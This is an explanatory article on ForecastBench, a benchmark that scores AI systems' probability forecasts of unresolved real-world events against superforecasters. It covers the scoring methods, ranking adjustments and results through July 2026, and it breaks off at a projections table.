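# ForecastBench: testing AI forecasters on events that have not yet happened

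## What does ForecastBench ask, and why only about the future?

ForecastBench is a benchmark that measures how accurately AI systems predict real-world events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run it since 2024. Every two weeks, FRI publishes a set of yes/no questions that have no answer yet. It collects probabilities from AI systems and scores them as the answers become known. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text, such as GPT or Claude. In 2024, FRI also put 200 of the questions to people so that it could compare the AI scores with human scores.

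Seven researchers designed the benchmark: Ezra Karger, Houtan Bastani, Zachary Jacobs and Philip Tetlock of FRI, Chen Yueh-Han of New York University, and Danny Halawi and Fred Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funds it. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) state in conference slides on *ForecastBench* that funding is guaranteed until at least mid-2027.

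A forecast is a number between 0 and 1. A question resolves when its outcome is known, to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For example, one question from September 2025 asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September of that year. A forecaster who said 0.1 would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the answer is no and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is yes. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

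The score squares the error so that forecasters can't improve their average score by shading a forecast above or below the event's probability. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 on events with a 30% chance, which is why FRI now adjusts scores for difficulty when forecasters have answered different questions.

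The human yardstick is the superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's research made the term familiar.

### Why old questions make a bad test

Before ForecastBench, researchers tested models on questions whose outcomes were already known, which is much quicker because the answers can be marked the same day. But an LLM learns from text up to some date, its knowledge cut-off, and may remember what happened before then. A careful tester therefore picks questions that resolved after the cut-off. For example, a model whose training text stops before the end of 2023 can fairly be asked whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated that year.

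In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave several reasons why this precaution fails. Newer models have later cut-offs. An earlier test led by Halawi used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and the training data of the newest models soon extended past that window. Stated cut-offs are also unreliable, because developers and testers usually estimate them from the dates of the pre-training data, the bulk text a model learns from first. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, can then add newer facts without changing the official date. Developers also have a financial interest in good results, which makes it tempting to tune their models to a public set of answered questions.

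This problem has already confused the debate about AI and superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses from the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes that papers claiming LLMs beat superforecasters used questions that had already been resolved, and that many of these papers report leaks of later information. The review does not accept their results as conclusive.

ForecastBench avoids these problems by asking only about events that have not happened. Even if a model's training cut-off is vague, its training data cannot contain an outcome that does not exist yet. FRI applies this rule strictly and does not let new models fill in forecasts for earlier rounds. The rule cannot stop a model from relying on other people's forecasts of the same event, some of which ForecastBench itself supplies.

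### How a round runs

ForecastBench takes its questions from a bank that a program updates daily at midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The bank draws on nine sources, all still in use in July 2026. The counts below come from Karger and colleagues' launch paper.

| Source | What it is | Questions in the bank at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | prediction market | 915 |
| Metaculus | forecasting platform | 722 |
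| Manifold | prediction market | 405 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | forecasting platform | 18 |
| ACLED | records of conflict and protest | 3,220 |
| Yahoo! Finance | financial prices | 509 |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia tables and facts | 428 |
| FRED | US economic data | 166 |
| DBnomics | collected statistical series | 52 |

Questions from the four forecasting sites are market questions. People wrote them, and the program favours those with a lot of trading because they tend to be better made. The India–Pakistan question came from the RAND initiative. Another in the same round, from Manifold, was "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?"

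Dataset questions come from the other five sources. The program generates them by filling in a fixed template from a data series. An ACLED question in the September 2025 round asked whether the Philippines would see more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day stretch of the preceding 360 days. That date was 90 days after forecasts were due. The same question can appear at horizons of 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days, so a forecaster may have to estimate the chance of an increase both a week and ten years ahead.

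For each round the program draws a sample from the bank. An LLM has already sorted the questions by topic and thrown out poor ones. The launch rules called for equal numbers from each source, spread evenly over topics, so that a system tuned to one kind of question would gain little. That matters most for ACLED, which supplied nearly three quarters of the dataset questions in the bank. (The RAND initiative, with 18 questions in all, can hardly have filled an equal share.)

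The sampling happens ten days before forecasts are due, when the program also records a freeze value for each question, which is the current market price or the latest figure in the data series. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, their October 2025 post announcing a revised benchmark, that FRI's prompts for dataset questions include this value. For market questions, models receive the price only on the Tournament leaderboard, which allows search, fine-tuning and combinations of models, and not on the Baseline leaderboard, which tests models as released and without tools.

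A market price can become outdated in the ten days between the freeze and the due date. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data, Dominus (2026) compared the prices on those two dates for 3,175 resolved market questions. The freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the due-date price had a score of 0.0767. A system that can search the web may find the newer price. Human forecasters also had the freeze value, which accompanied all 90 market questions that Dominus found in the human set. One superforecaster wrote in their notes that a price of 36% was about right.

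The delay allows time for the human surveys, which take ten days to run. AI teams get far less time. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, FRI publishes the question set at midnight UTC on the due date, and teams must upload their forecasts before the next midnight. Karger and colleagues wanted a short window, to leave teams little time to game the test, and a question set too large to sensibly answer by hand.

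After that, the program checks every night for new outcomes. Dataset questions resolve against the latest available data, which can include later revisions. Market questions resolve when the platform hosting them declares a result, and some are nearly settled when the forecasts come in. The India–Pakistan question, for example, had two days left. By Dominus's count, half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

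### From 1,000 questions to 500

A round now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Each market question takes one forecast and each dataset question takes up to eight, so a full submission has at most 250 + (250 × 8) = 2,250 probabilities.

At launch, models had to make five times as many forecasts. The set had 1,000 questions, and half were combination questions, each of which joined two ordinary questions from the same source. A combination question required four probabilities: that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. For a pair of dataset questions, a model had to give these four probabilities at all eight horizons, making 32 forecasts. The slides by Karger and colleagues give the total as 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32), or 11,250 forecasts.

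The format tested whether a forecaster understands how events are related, which single questions don't test. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a record high for the S&P 500, an American share index, has little to do with who wins the next men's football World Cup, so multiplying the two probabilities gives a good estimate of the chance of both. But a record high has a lot to do with whether the United States enters a recession, so multiplying those probabilities gives a bad estimate.

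No person answered the combination questions. Superforecasters' time is expensive, so FRI asked them only ordinary questions. To include people in the combination ranking, FRI multiplied their separate forecasts as though every pair of events were independent. According to the slides, this shortcut put humans at a disadvantage.

The slides, from a conference in late April 2025, still describe 1,000 questions. Bastani and colleagues' October post describes 500 with no combinations, so FRI dropped the combinations between the two. The post doesn't say why. FRI may have dropped them because they lacked human answers, since comparison with people is the main thing that sets ForecastBench apart. It may also have wanted to make entering easier for outside teams, which it was inviting at the time, since a submission now needs only a fifth as many forecasts.

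Two rules for skipped questions also changed. At launch, FRI replaced a missing market forecast with the crowd's forecast on the due date and a missing dataset forecast with 0.5. Karger and colleagues admitted that the market rule might seem too generous, since a system could in principle skip every market question and receive the market's accuracy, but they did not want teams to gain an edge merely by scraping the market websites. Dominus reports stricter rules in August 2026, under which a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard and any missing forecast counts as 0.5.

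The other change concerns market questions that are still open. FRI at first gave them a provisional score, the squared distance between the forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. A model that gave a Mars landing 5% when the crowd said 3% would have scored 0.0004, even if the real outcome was years away. FRI reasoned that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as the deadline nears. Provisional scores let every market question count from the start, but until a question resolved, they rewarded agreement with the crowd. The market scores that Dominus traced through the code in 2026 are based on resolved questions. This measure is sounder but covers fewer questions. Two years after superforecasters answered the July 2024 questions, only 57 of their market questions counted.

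### The price of waiting

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call questions about the future the ideal test but note that it takes a long time. ForecastBench therefore publishes early rankings. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, a new entry appears on a preliminary leaderboard once 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after submission. Only the seven-day forecasts can have come due by then. The entry joins the Tournament leaderboard after 50 days, when the longest dataset horizon to have come due is 30 days. Nobody can score the three-year forecasts from the first human round until July 2027, or the ten-year forecasts until 2034. The results so far therefore show much less about long-range forecasting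 than the horizons listed in the design suggest.

Teams also cannot rerun a round. A team that improves its system in March cannot test it on the January questions, because the answers are online by then. It has to enter a new round with new questions, so any change in its score is partly due to the different questions.

The dataset questions follow the same templates each time, though the events are new, and the benchmark's code is public. A team can therefore prepare for questions about riots in the Philippines or a move in expected inflation by building a tool for each data series in advance. FRI may not mind, since a good statistical tool for conflict data is useful for real forecasting. But a high score on dataset questions could reflect preparation for five known sources more than skill with unfamiliar ones. FRI said in July 2026 that it would update the dataset questions that autumn.

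Researchers can make a forecasting test repeatable by using past questions and limiting what the AI can search. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. They took 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by December, and saved about 10,000 web pages for each one. AI agents search these saved pages instead of the live web, so the test can be rerun later on the same evidence.

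Controlling the evidence a model sees helps show how much its score depends on its own research. When Liptay and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 do its own research, it got a Brier score of 0.131. When they gave it prepared research summaries and didn't allow further searching, its score worsened to 0.153, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.141 on the same summaries. Opus 4.6's lead over the other agents therefore seems to come more from finding evidence than from judging it. ForecastBench's rankings could not separate skill at finding evidence from skill at judging it.

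However, a frozen library controls only what a model can look up, not what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cut-off, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. FutureSearch's previous question set, also written in 2025, already predates the cut-offs of most leading models. Restricting the search tool only postpones the expiry problem that Karger and colleagues described in 2024.

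FRI has also tested forecasters on simulated events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's cities, treasury and technology, and predict, for example, whether a particular civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then plays the rest of the game, so the answers are available immediately.

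Games also let researchers score forecasts of what a change would cause. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, switched one civilisation's government to a republic, and played the altered version to see what followed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, sees this as the main attraction because policy-makers want to know what each of their choices would cause, but in the real world they can only see what follows from the one they make.

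Freeciv's weakness as a test is that it has fixed rules and scripted computer opponents, and Lee and colleagues do not offer it as a substitute for real events. Across 30 models, the ranking in the game had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The rankings are related, but a model's place in one predicts its place in the other poorly.

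## How are forecasters who answered different questions ranked together?

The superforecasters on ForecastBench answered questions only once, in July 2024. FRI has since tested hundreds of AI entries on newer questions. When it compared the superforecasters with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, the two had answered none of the same questions, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge.

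At launch, Karger and colleagues ranked people and models by their average Brier scores, which was fair because both groups had answered the same 200 questions. When forecasters answer different questions, raw averages are misleading, because even a perfect forecaster scores worse on uncertain events than on near-certain ones. A model that entered in a round of mostly near-certain events would tend to score better than an equally good model that entered in a round of less certain ones.

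In October 2025, FRI therefore switched to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. FRI estimates how hard each question was, subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's score, and adds back the average difficulty so that the result can be read like an ordinary Brier score. It estimates difficulty differently for dataset questions and market questions.

### Dataset questions

For dataset questions, FRI uses a two-way fixed effects model, which splits every score into three parts:

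score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

Each forecaster's effect is the same on every question, and each question's effect is the same for every forecaster. The error is whatever these two effects don't explain. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) adds an overall constant to the same equation, which doesn't change the ranking.

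Suppose forecasters A and B each answer two questions, and only one question is the same for both.

| | Easy question | Shared question | Hard question | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.16 | not answered | 0.11 |
| B | not answered | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Lower scores are better. B did better than A by 0.02 on the question they both answered, although A seems to be far ahead overall. In the model, this gap is the difference in skill, so A has an effect of +0.01 and B has an effect of −0.01. The three questions then have difficulties of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, and adding the effects to these reproduces all four scores exactly. Subtracting the difficulties from the scores and adding back their average of 0.15 gives adjusted scores of 0.16 for A and 0.14 for B.

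The easy and hard questions don't affect this result. If A had scored 0.40 on the easy question, the model would have estimated that question's difficulty at 0.39, because nobody else answered it, and B would still lead by 0.02. But if B had scored 0.18 on the shared question instead of 0.14, A would lead by 0.02. In a real round, many forecasters answer hundreds of questions, so no single question matters this much, but the comparison still depends entirely on questions that forecasters have in common.

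The superforecasters and the models of 2026 answered no questions in common, so the ranking has to compare them through intermediate models. Suppose superforecasters beat model X by 0.04 on questions from 2024, model Y beats X by 0.03 on questions from 2025, and model Z beats Y by 0.02 on questions from 2026. Adding these up puts Z ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01. Each of the three differences is uncertain, however. If each has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, Z's lead has a standard error of about 0.017, which is larger than the lead itself.

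The chain also assumes that X forecasts as well in 2025 as it did in 2024, which is doubtful because an LLM's knowledge becomes outdated. If X does worse on the new questions as a result, the difficulty estimates for those questions will be too high, and newer entries will get too much credit. Probably for this reason, FRI leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cut-off, a rule that Dominus describes. A model's knowledge can still become outdated within that year.

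Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in its April 2026 commentary *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is extrapolated and not head-to-head, though it called the adjustment a serious attempt at the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted in July 2026 that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for that autumn, which would give people and current models some questions in common.

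### Market questions

Difficulty is simpler to estimate for market questions, because each one has a market price that can be scored as a forecast. On the Tournament leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 0.30 and the event did not happen, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 0.20 has a raw score of 0.04, and subtracting the difficulty gives 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative difference means that the forecaster did better than the market.

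Dominus gives the superforecasters' figures for August 2026. On their 57 resolved market questions they had a raw score of 0.0830, and the market had 0.1003:

0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

FRI then adds the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions in the pool, which was 0.0769:

−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

Adding the average keeps scores on the usual scale. Someone who answered every question in the pool with 50% would still score 0.25, since 0.25 − 0.0769 + 0.0769 = 0.25.

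Subtracting the market's score can't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount. Vaticinus Research found identical rankings before and after the subtraction in 25 ForecastBench rounds. The subtraction can affect the ranking only when forecasters answered different questions, as the superforecasters and recent models did.

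That comparison needs no chain of intermediate models, but it assumes that market prices were as accurate in 2024 as they are now. The market scored 0.1003 on the superforecasters' questions and 0.0769 on the whole pool. The adjustment attributes the entire difference to the superforecasters' questions being harder. If some of it came from less accurate prices in 2024, the superforecasters were measured against a weaker benchmark than today's models are, and −0.0173 overstates how well they did.

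The ranking also assumes that a forecaster's margin over the market does not depend on how hard the question is. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that the margin does depend on difficulty. When the market's Brier score is 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. Forecasters therefore do better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market, and an entry with an unusually hard set of questions could benefit. Based on 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, Dominus estimated that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their margin only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

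FRI also tested the adjustment by simulation, where the true ranking of the forecasters is available for comparison. Its technical report, *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*, measures how closely each scoring method recovers that ranking with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. By Dominus's account of the report, the results were:

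| Scoring method | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer Score (compares forecasters on the same question) | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier Skill Score (compares with a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Some of the simulations selected questions whose difficulty for the market was very different from their difficulty for the forecasters, which is where subtracting the market's score should work worst. The results are a good reason to prefer the adjusted score to the raw one. But a correlation of 0.91 describes the whole ranking, and a method that separates good forecasters from bad ones very well can still misorder those who are close together at the top, as superforecasters and the best AI systems are.

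### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the adjusted scores as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The superforecasters' market score of 0.0596 has a square root of about 0.244, so their index is 75.6. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give two reasons for the change. Brier scores are in squared units, which few people can picture, and decision-makers expect higher numbers to be better. On the new scale, perfect foresight scores 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0.

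A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70. A forecaster would get this score by saying 70% for every event that happened and 30% for every event that didn't. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time, but would have an index of 51.

FRI at first stated that the index is strictly proper, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the error, and FRI withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026.

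The index can reward exaggeration, as an example with a single question shows. With one question, the square root cancels the square, and the index becomes 100 × (1 − |*f* − *o*|), where *f* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 0.7 gets 70 if it happens and 30 if it doesn't, for an expected index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 1 gets 100 or 0, for an expected index of 70.

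The incentive nearly disappears when there are many questions, because FRI averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. The average of many scores is usually close to its expected value, so the forecasts that minimise the expected Brier score also come very close to maximising the expected index. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated that with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench scores entries on hundreds of questions, although some are related.

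The mistake did not affect the rankings either. A lower average Brier score always gives a higher index, so ranking forecasters by the score or by the index gives the same order. The order could have changed if FRI had taken the square root of each question's score before averaging.

Switching from Brier scores to the index does affect trends. FRI estimates when models will match superforecasters by fitting a straight line to past scores, and a straight line in Brier scores becomes a curve in the index. Changing the metric moved the estimate from March to May 2027 without any new forecasts. Dominus found that the public leaderboard file switches from Brier scores to index values after 4 March 2026 but keeps the same column names, so anyone downloading it could confuse the two.

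### Why the superforecasters' score fell

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although they had made no new forecasts and their margin over the market was still −0.0173. Dominus traced the fall to the pool average that FRI adds back, which had risen by 36.9% as the set of resolved questions changed. The April average in this table was calculated from the published index.

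| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of the pool | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

(One more of the superforecasters' questions resolved in July, but this changed their margin very little.)

The same pool average applies to every entry on a given day, so on market questions it affects the gaps between entries but not their order. The gaps change because the same difference in Brier score produces a smaller difference in the index when scores are worse. An entry as accurate as the due-date price would have had an index of 76.3 in April and 72.3 in August. The superforecasters' lead over that entry would have shrunk from 4.0 points to 3.3 with no change in anyone's accuracy.

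Readers therefore cannot compare an index from April with one from August. Dominus recommends quoting the margin over the market, which stays fixed once a forecaster's questions have resolved.

### Three leaderboards and one overall score

FRI publishes three rankings, and an entry can have a different place on each.

| Leaderboard | Which entries | What counts | Difficulty of market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
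| Preliminary | new submissions | dataset questions only | does not apply |
| Baseline | models as released, without tools or market prices | dataset and market questions | two-way fixed effects |
| Tournament | any method, including search and combinations of models | dataset and market questions | the market's Brier score on the due date |

FRI told Dominus that the due-date price is a suitable reference for Tournament entries because they can use tools, while Baseline models are at a disadvantage. The choice of reference also affects how stable the scores are. Over five days in August 2026, the estimated difficulty of all 2,987 market questions changed on the Baseline leaderboard, and none changed on the Tournament leaderboard. FRI plans to retire the Baseline ranking.

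New entries to the Tournament leaderboard must wait 50 days because, according to Bastani and colleagues, a reliable estimate of accuracy takes about that long. Dominus reports from FRI's stability analysis that even then, only about 70% of the top quarter on market questions stay in that quarter.

To get the overall score, FRI averages an entry's dataset score and market score with equal weight, then converts the result to the index. For example, the superforecasters had 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions on the Tournament leaderboard of 20 April 2026, as reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on an AI forecasting system. These correspond to Brier scores of 0.1303 and 0.0388, and their average of 0.0846 converts to the published overall index of 70.9. Averaging the two index values directly would give 72.1.

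Weighting dataset and market questions equally keeps dataset questions, which have eight horizons, from dominating the result. In August 2026, the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset questions and 57 resolved market questions. The human set contained only 110 separate dataset questions, so most of the 521 are the same questions at different horizons.

The drawback is that each market result counts about nine times as much as each dataset result, and there are only 57 market results. On the April leaderboard, the 95% confidence interval was 62.6 to 65.2 for the superforecasters' dataset index and 76.3 to 85.8 for their market index. A single outcome can matter. Suppose the superforecasters gave an event a 10% chance and the market forecast was 20%. If the event does not happen, they beat the market by 0.03 on that question, and if it does, they lose by 0.17. Averaged over 57 questions,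 that 0.20 difference is 0.0035, a fifth of the superforecasters' margin over the market.

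## How have AI systems done against people since 2024?

The human scores on ForecastBench come from July 2024, when Karger and colleagues put 200 questions to members of the public and to superforecasters.

FRI recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that finds participants for surveys. Each person spent an hour on 20 questions picked at random and gave a probability and a reason for each. Each question received answers from at least 40 people, and from 49 on average.

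The 39 superforecasters had nine days. They began alone, also with 20 random questions each. About halfway through, FRI moved them into a group stage, where they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and answer more than their original 20. Every question got at least three forecasts, and eight on average. FRI scored the median forecast of each group, so the human entries on the leaderboard combine several people's judgement. A typical superforecaster working alone would probably do worse.

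FRI tested 17 LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in seven set-ups. In the simplest, the model gave a probability straight away. In the second, it first reasoned by following written instructions, called a scratchpad prompt. The third added news articles, which an LLM found by writing search queries, filtered for relevance and summarised. Three more repeated these set-ups but also gave the model freeze values, which for market questions were the crowd's forecasts. The last combined nine forecasts, made by giving three models each of three prompts written by superforecasters.

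| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values and news | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without freeze values | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

All three Claude entries used the scratchpad prompt. The dataset scores cover horizons of up to 180 days, and some market scores were provisional because their questions were still open.

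The superforecasters beat both the public and the best model, Claude (p < 0.001 for both). The public and Claude scored almost the same overall, but Claude did better on dataset questions and the public on market questions. The best score by a model without access to market prices was 0.136, also from Claude. Its dataset score was the same with and without those prices, so the difference between its two overall scores came entirely from market questions.

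On the full set of 1,000 questions, retrieved news worsened the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 0.123 to 0.143), GPT-4o (from 0.128 to 0.137) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 0.134 to 0.139).

The models did especially badly on combination questions. With these included, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130, against an estimated 0.076 for superforecasters and 0.096 for the public. The human estimates assume that the paired events are independent, so the real gap was probably larger.

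### October 2025: models pass the public

By October 2025, the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. Superforecasters were still first, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5 was the best model at 0.101.

A model can take several places in the ranking with different prompts, so the public's fall does not mean that 20 different models had overtaken it. In the 2024 ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held four of the top ten places. But the best models had clearly improved. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131. GPT-4.5 improved on that by 0.030, which was more than the 0.020 that still separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters.

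Bastani and colleagues also compared both scores with 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. Superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. GPT-4.5 did this well partly because it mostly repeated market prices. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions.

### January 2026: outside teams take second place

FRI opened the Tournament leaderboard to outside teams in October 2025. By January, two of them were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters and ahead of all the models FRI ran itself. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how the two systems worked.

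xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, used an early version of Grok 4.20. It gave the model the question and access to web search, search of posts on X, and a tool for running Python code. The model made eight forecasts, and xAI submitted their average.

Cassi, a company that builds AI forecasters, used a longer process. Its system broke each question into smaller ones, wrote search queries, retrieved recent material and filtered it for relevance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, then made forecasts, and another LLM reviewed their reasoning and produced a final probability. For market questions, the system compared this probability with the market price. If the two were far apart, an LLM could reconsider the forecast.

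This last step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half the remaining gap to the superforecasters. Cassi's search and filtering may have helped too, but xAI did as well with a much simpler system, so the results don't show that a complicated process is necessary.

The gap was about the same in March, when superforecasters had a Brier Index of 70.6 and the two systems had 67.9. On market questions in April, superforecasters scored 80.3 and the nearest AI entry scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment figures that Dominus confirmed.

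### July 2026: likely parity

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On 29 June, Cassi's newer entry became the first AI system to pass superforecasters on market questions.

Superforecasters were still first overall on 6 July, with an index of 69.3. Lightning Rod (2026), a company with its own entry on the leaderboard, reported that several AI systems now scored within the superforecasters' confidence interval. Its model Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, was fourth with 67.7.

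On 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them. Cassi had kept the same basic design as in January but improved how the system gathered and organised information. FRI gave these p-values for the comparison with superforecasters:

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
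| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Even if an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters could come out ahead through luck in which questions came up and how they turned out. FRI's p-value is the chance that luck alone would give them a lead at least as large as the one observed. FRI estimates this chance by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the resolved questions. For Cassi, the chance is 41%, so the superforecasters' lead is very weak evidence that they are more accurate.

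A p-value of 0.41 does not mean there is a 41% chance that the two are equally accurate. It also doesn't show that they are, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. FRI could test for parity directly by choosing a gap small enough to ignore and checking whether the data rule out a larger one, but its July post doesn't do this. The p-values near 0.15 are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but they suggest that superforecasters may still be slightly ahead of the xAI and Google DeepMind entries.

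FRI was similarly cautious, judging the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

The evidence for an AI lead was stronger on dataset questions. Seventeen entries ranked above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Until shortly before, only one entry had done so, and it came from Google DeepMind. The top three came from Torchcast, whose system uses several AI agents to gather evidence and develop different views of a question. FRI expected many of the 17 to stay ahead on dataset questions once they joined the Tournament leaderboard.

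### An earlier parity result, on old questions

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025) had already reported parity with superforecasters. A system from Bridgewater AIA Labs got a Brier score of 0.1076 on the July 2024 questions, against 0.1110 for superforecasters, but the researchers ran the test after the outcomes were known.

In the AIA Forecaster, ten AI agents research a question separately, and each decides what to search for next based on what it has found. A supervising agent then runs more searches to settle their disagreements. It replaces their average forecast only if it is highly confident in the change.

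A final formula moves the forecast away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that LLMs are too cautious. The formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, so a forecast of 70% becomes about 81%. Cassi did not use such a correction and reported that current LLMs were already well calibrated.

The AIA Forecaster scored better than the superforecasters only after the final step, which applied the formula. A single agent's forecasts scored 0.1182, the average of ten scored 0.1140, and the supervisor lowered this to 0.1125, still slightly worse than the superforecasters. When Alur and colleagues also applied the formula to the superforecasters' forecasts, the AIA Forecaster still scored better.

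The system's searches also help explain why news did not help in the 2024 study. Search improved the system's score from 0.116 to 0.085 on that study's market questions when it had no access to market prices. The 2024 models had to write their search queries in advance and could not follow up on what they found. Most of the top entries also had market prices, which already reflect much of the news.

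The superforecasters' score of 0.1110 differs from the 0.096 in the original study because the two studies weighted the questions differently. Alur and colleagues averaged all 498 forecasts, 422 of which were on dataset questions. Karger and colleagues gave dataset and market questions equal weight. With equal weighting, the AIA system's lead shrinks from 0.0034 to about 0.0015.

When a system is tested on old questions, its searches may turn up the answer. Alur and colleagues checked 502 search records by hand and estimated that 1.65% of search results contained later information. Excluding everything that their automatic checker flagged barely changed the score, which went from 0.1159 to 0.1161 before the supervisor and the formula were applied. Leaks in the search results therefore don't seem to explain the parity result.

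A more serious problem is that the researchers compared search tools, ways of combining forecasts and correction formulas on the same July 2024 questions, so their choices may suit those questions unusually well. To reduce this risk, they took the √3 in the formula from earlier research. In a separate test on live questions, the system scored 0.1002 on 64 resolved markets, against 0.1111 for the market price, but this was too few markets to establish a difference, and no superforecasters took part.

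FRI's July 2026 result avoids these problems because every team submitted its forecasts before the outcomes occurred. But the AIA test compared the system and the superforecasters on the same questions, an advantage FRI's comparison lacks.

### Were the projections right?

Karger and colleagues made the first projections in 2024 by comparing models' Brier scores with two measures of general capability. One was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

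The trend lines reached the superforecasters' score at a rating of about 1406 (95% interval 1346 to 1633) and at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ calculations (95% interval about 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁸). The compute range was too wide to be of much use for planning. Neither projection gave a date or accounted for systems like Cassi's, which improve on individual models by adding search and combining forecasts.

From October 2025, FRI projected dates from the straight-line trend in the best models' scores.

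| Projection made | Metric | Date of parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
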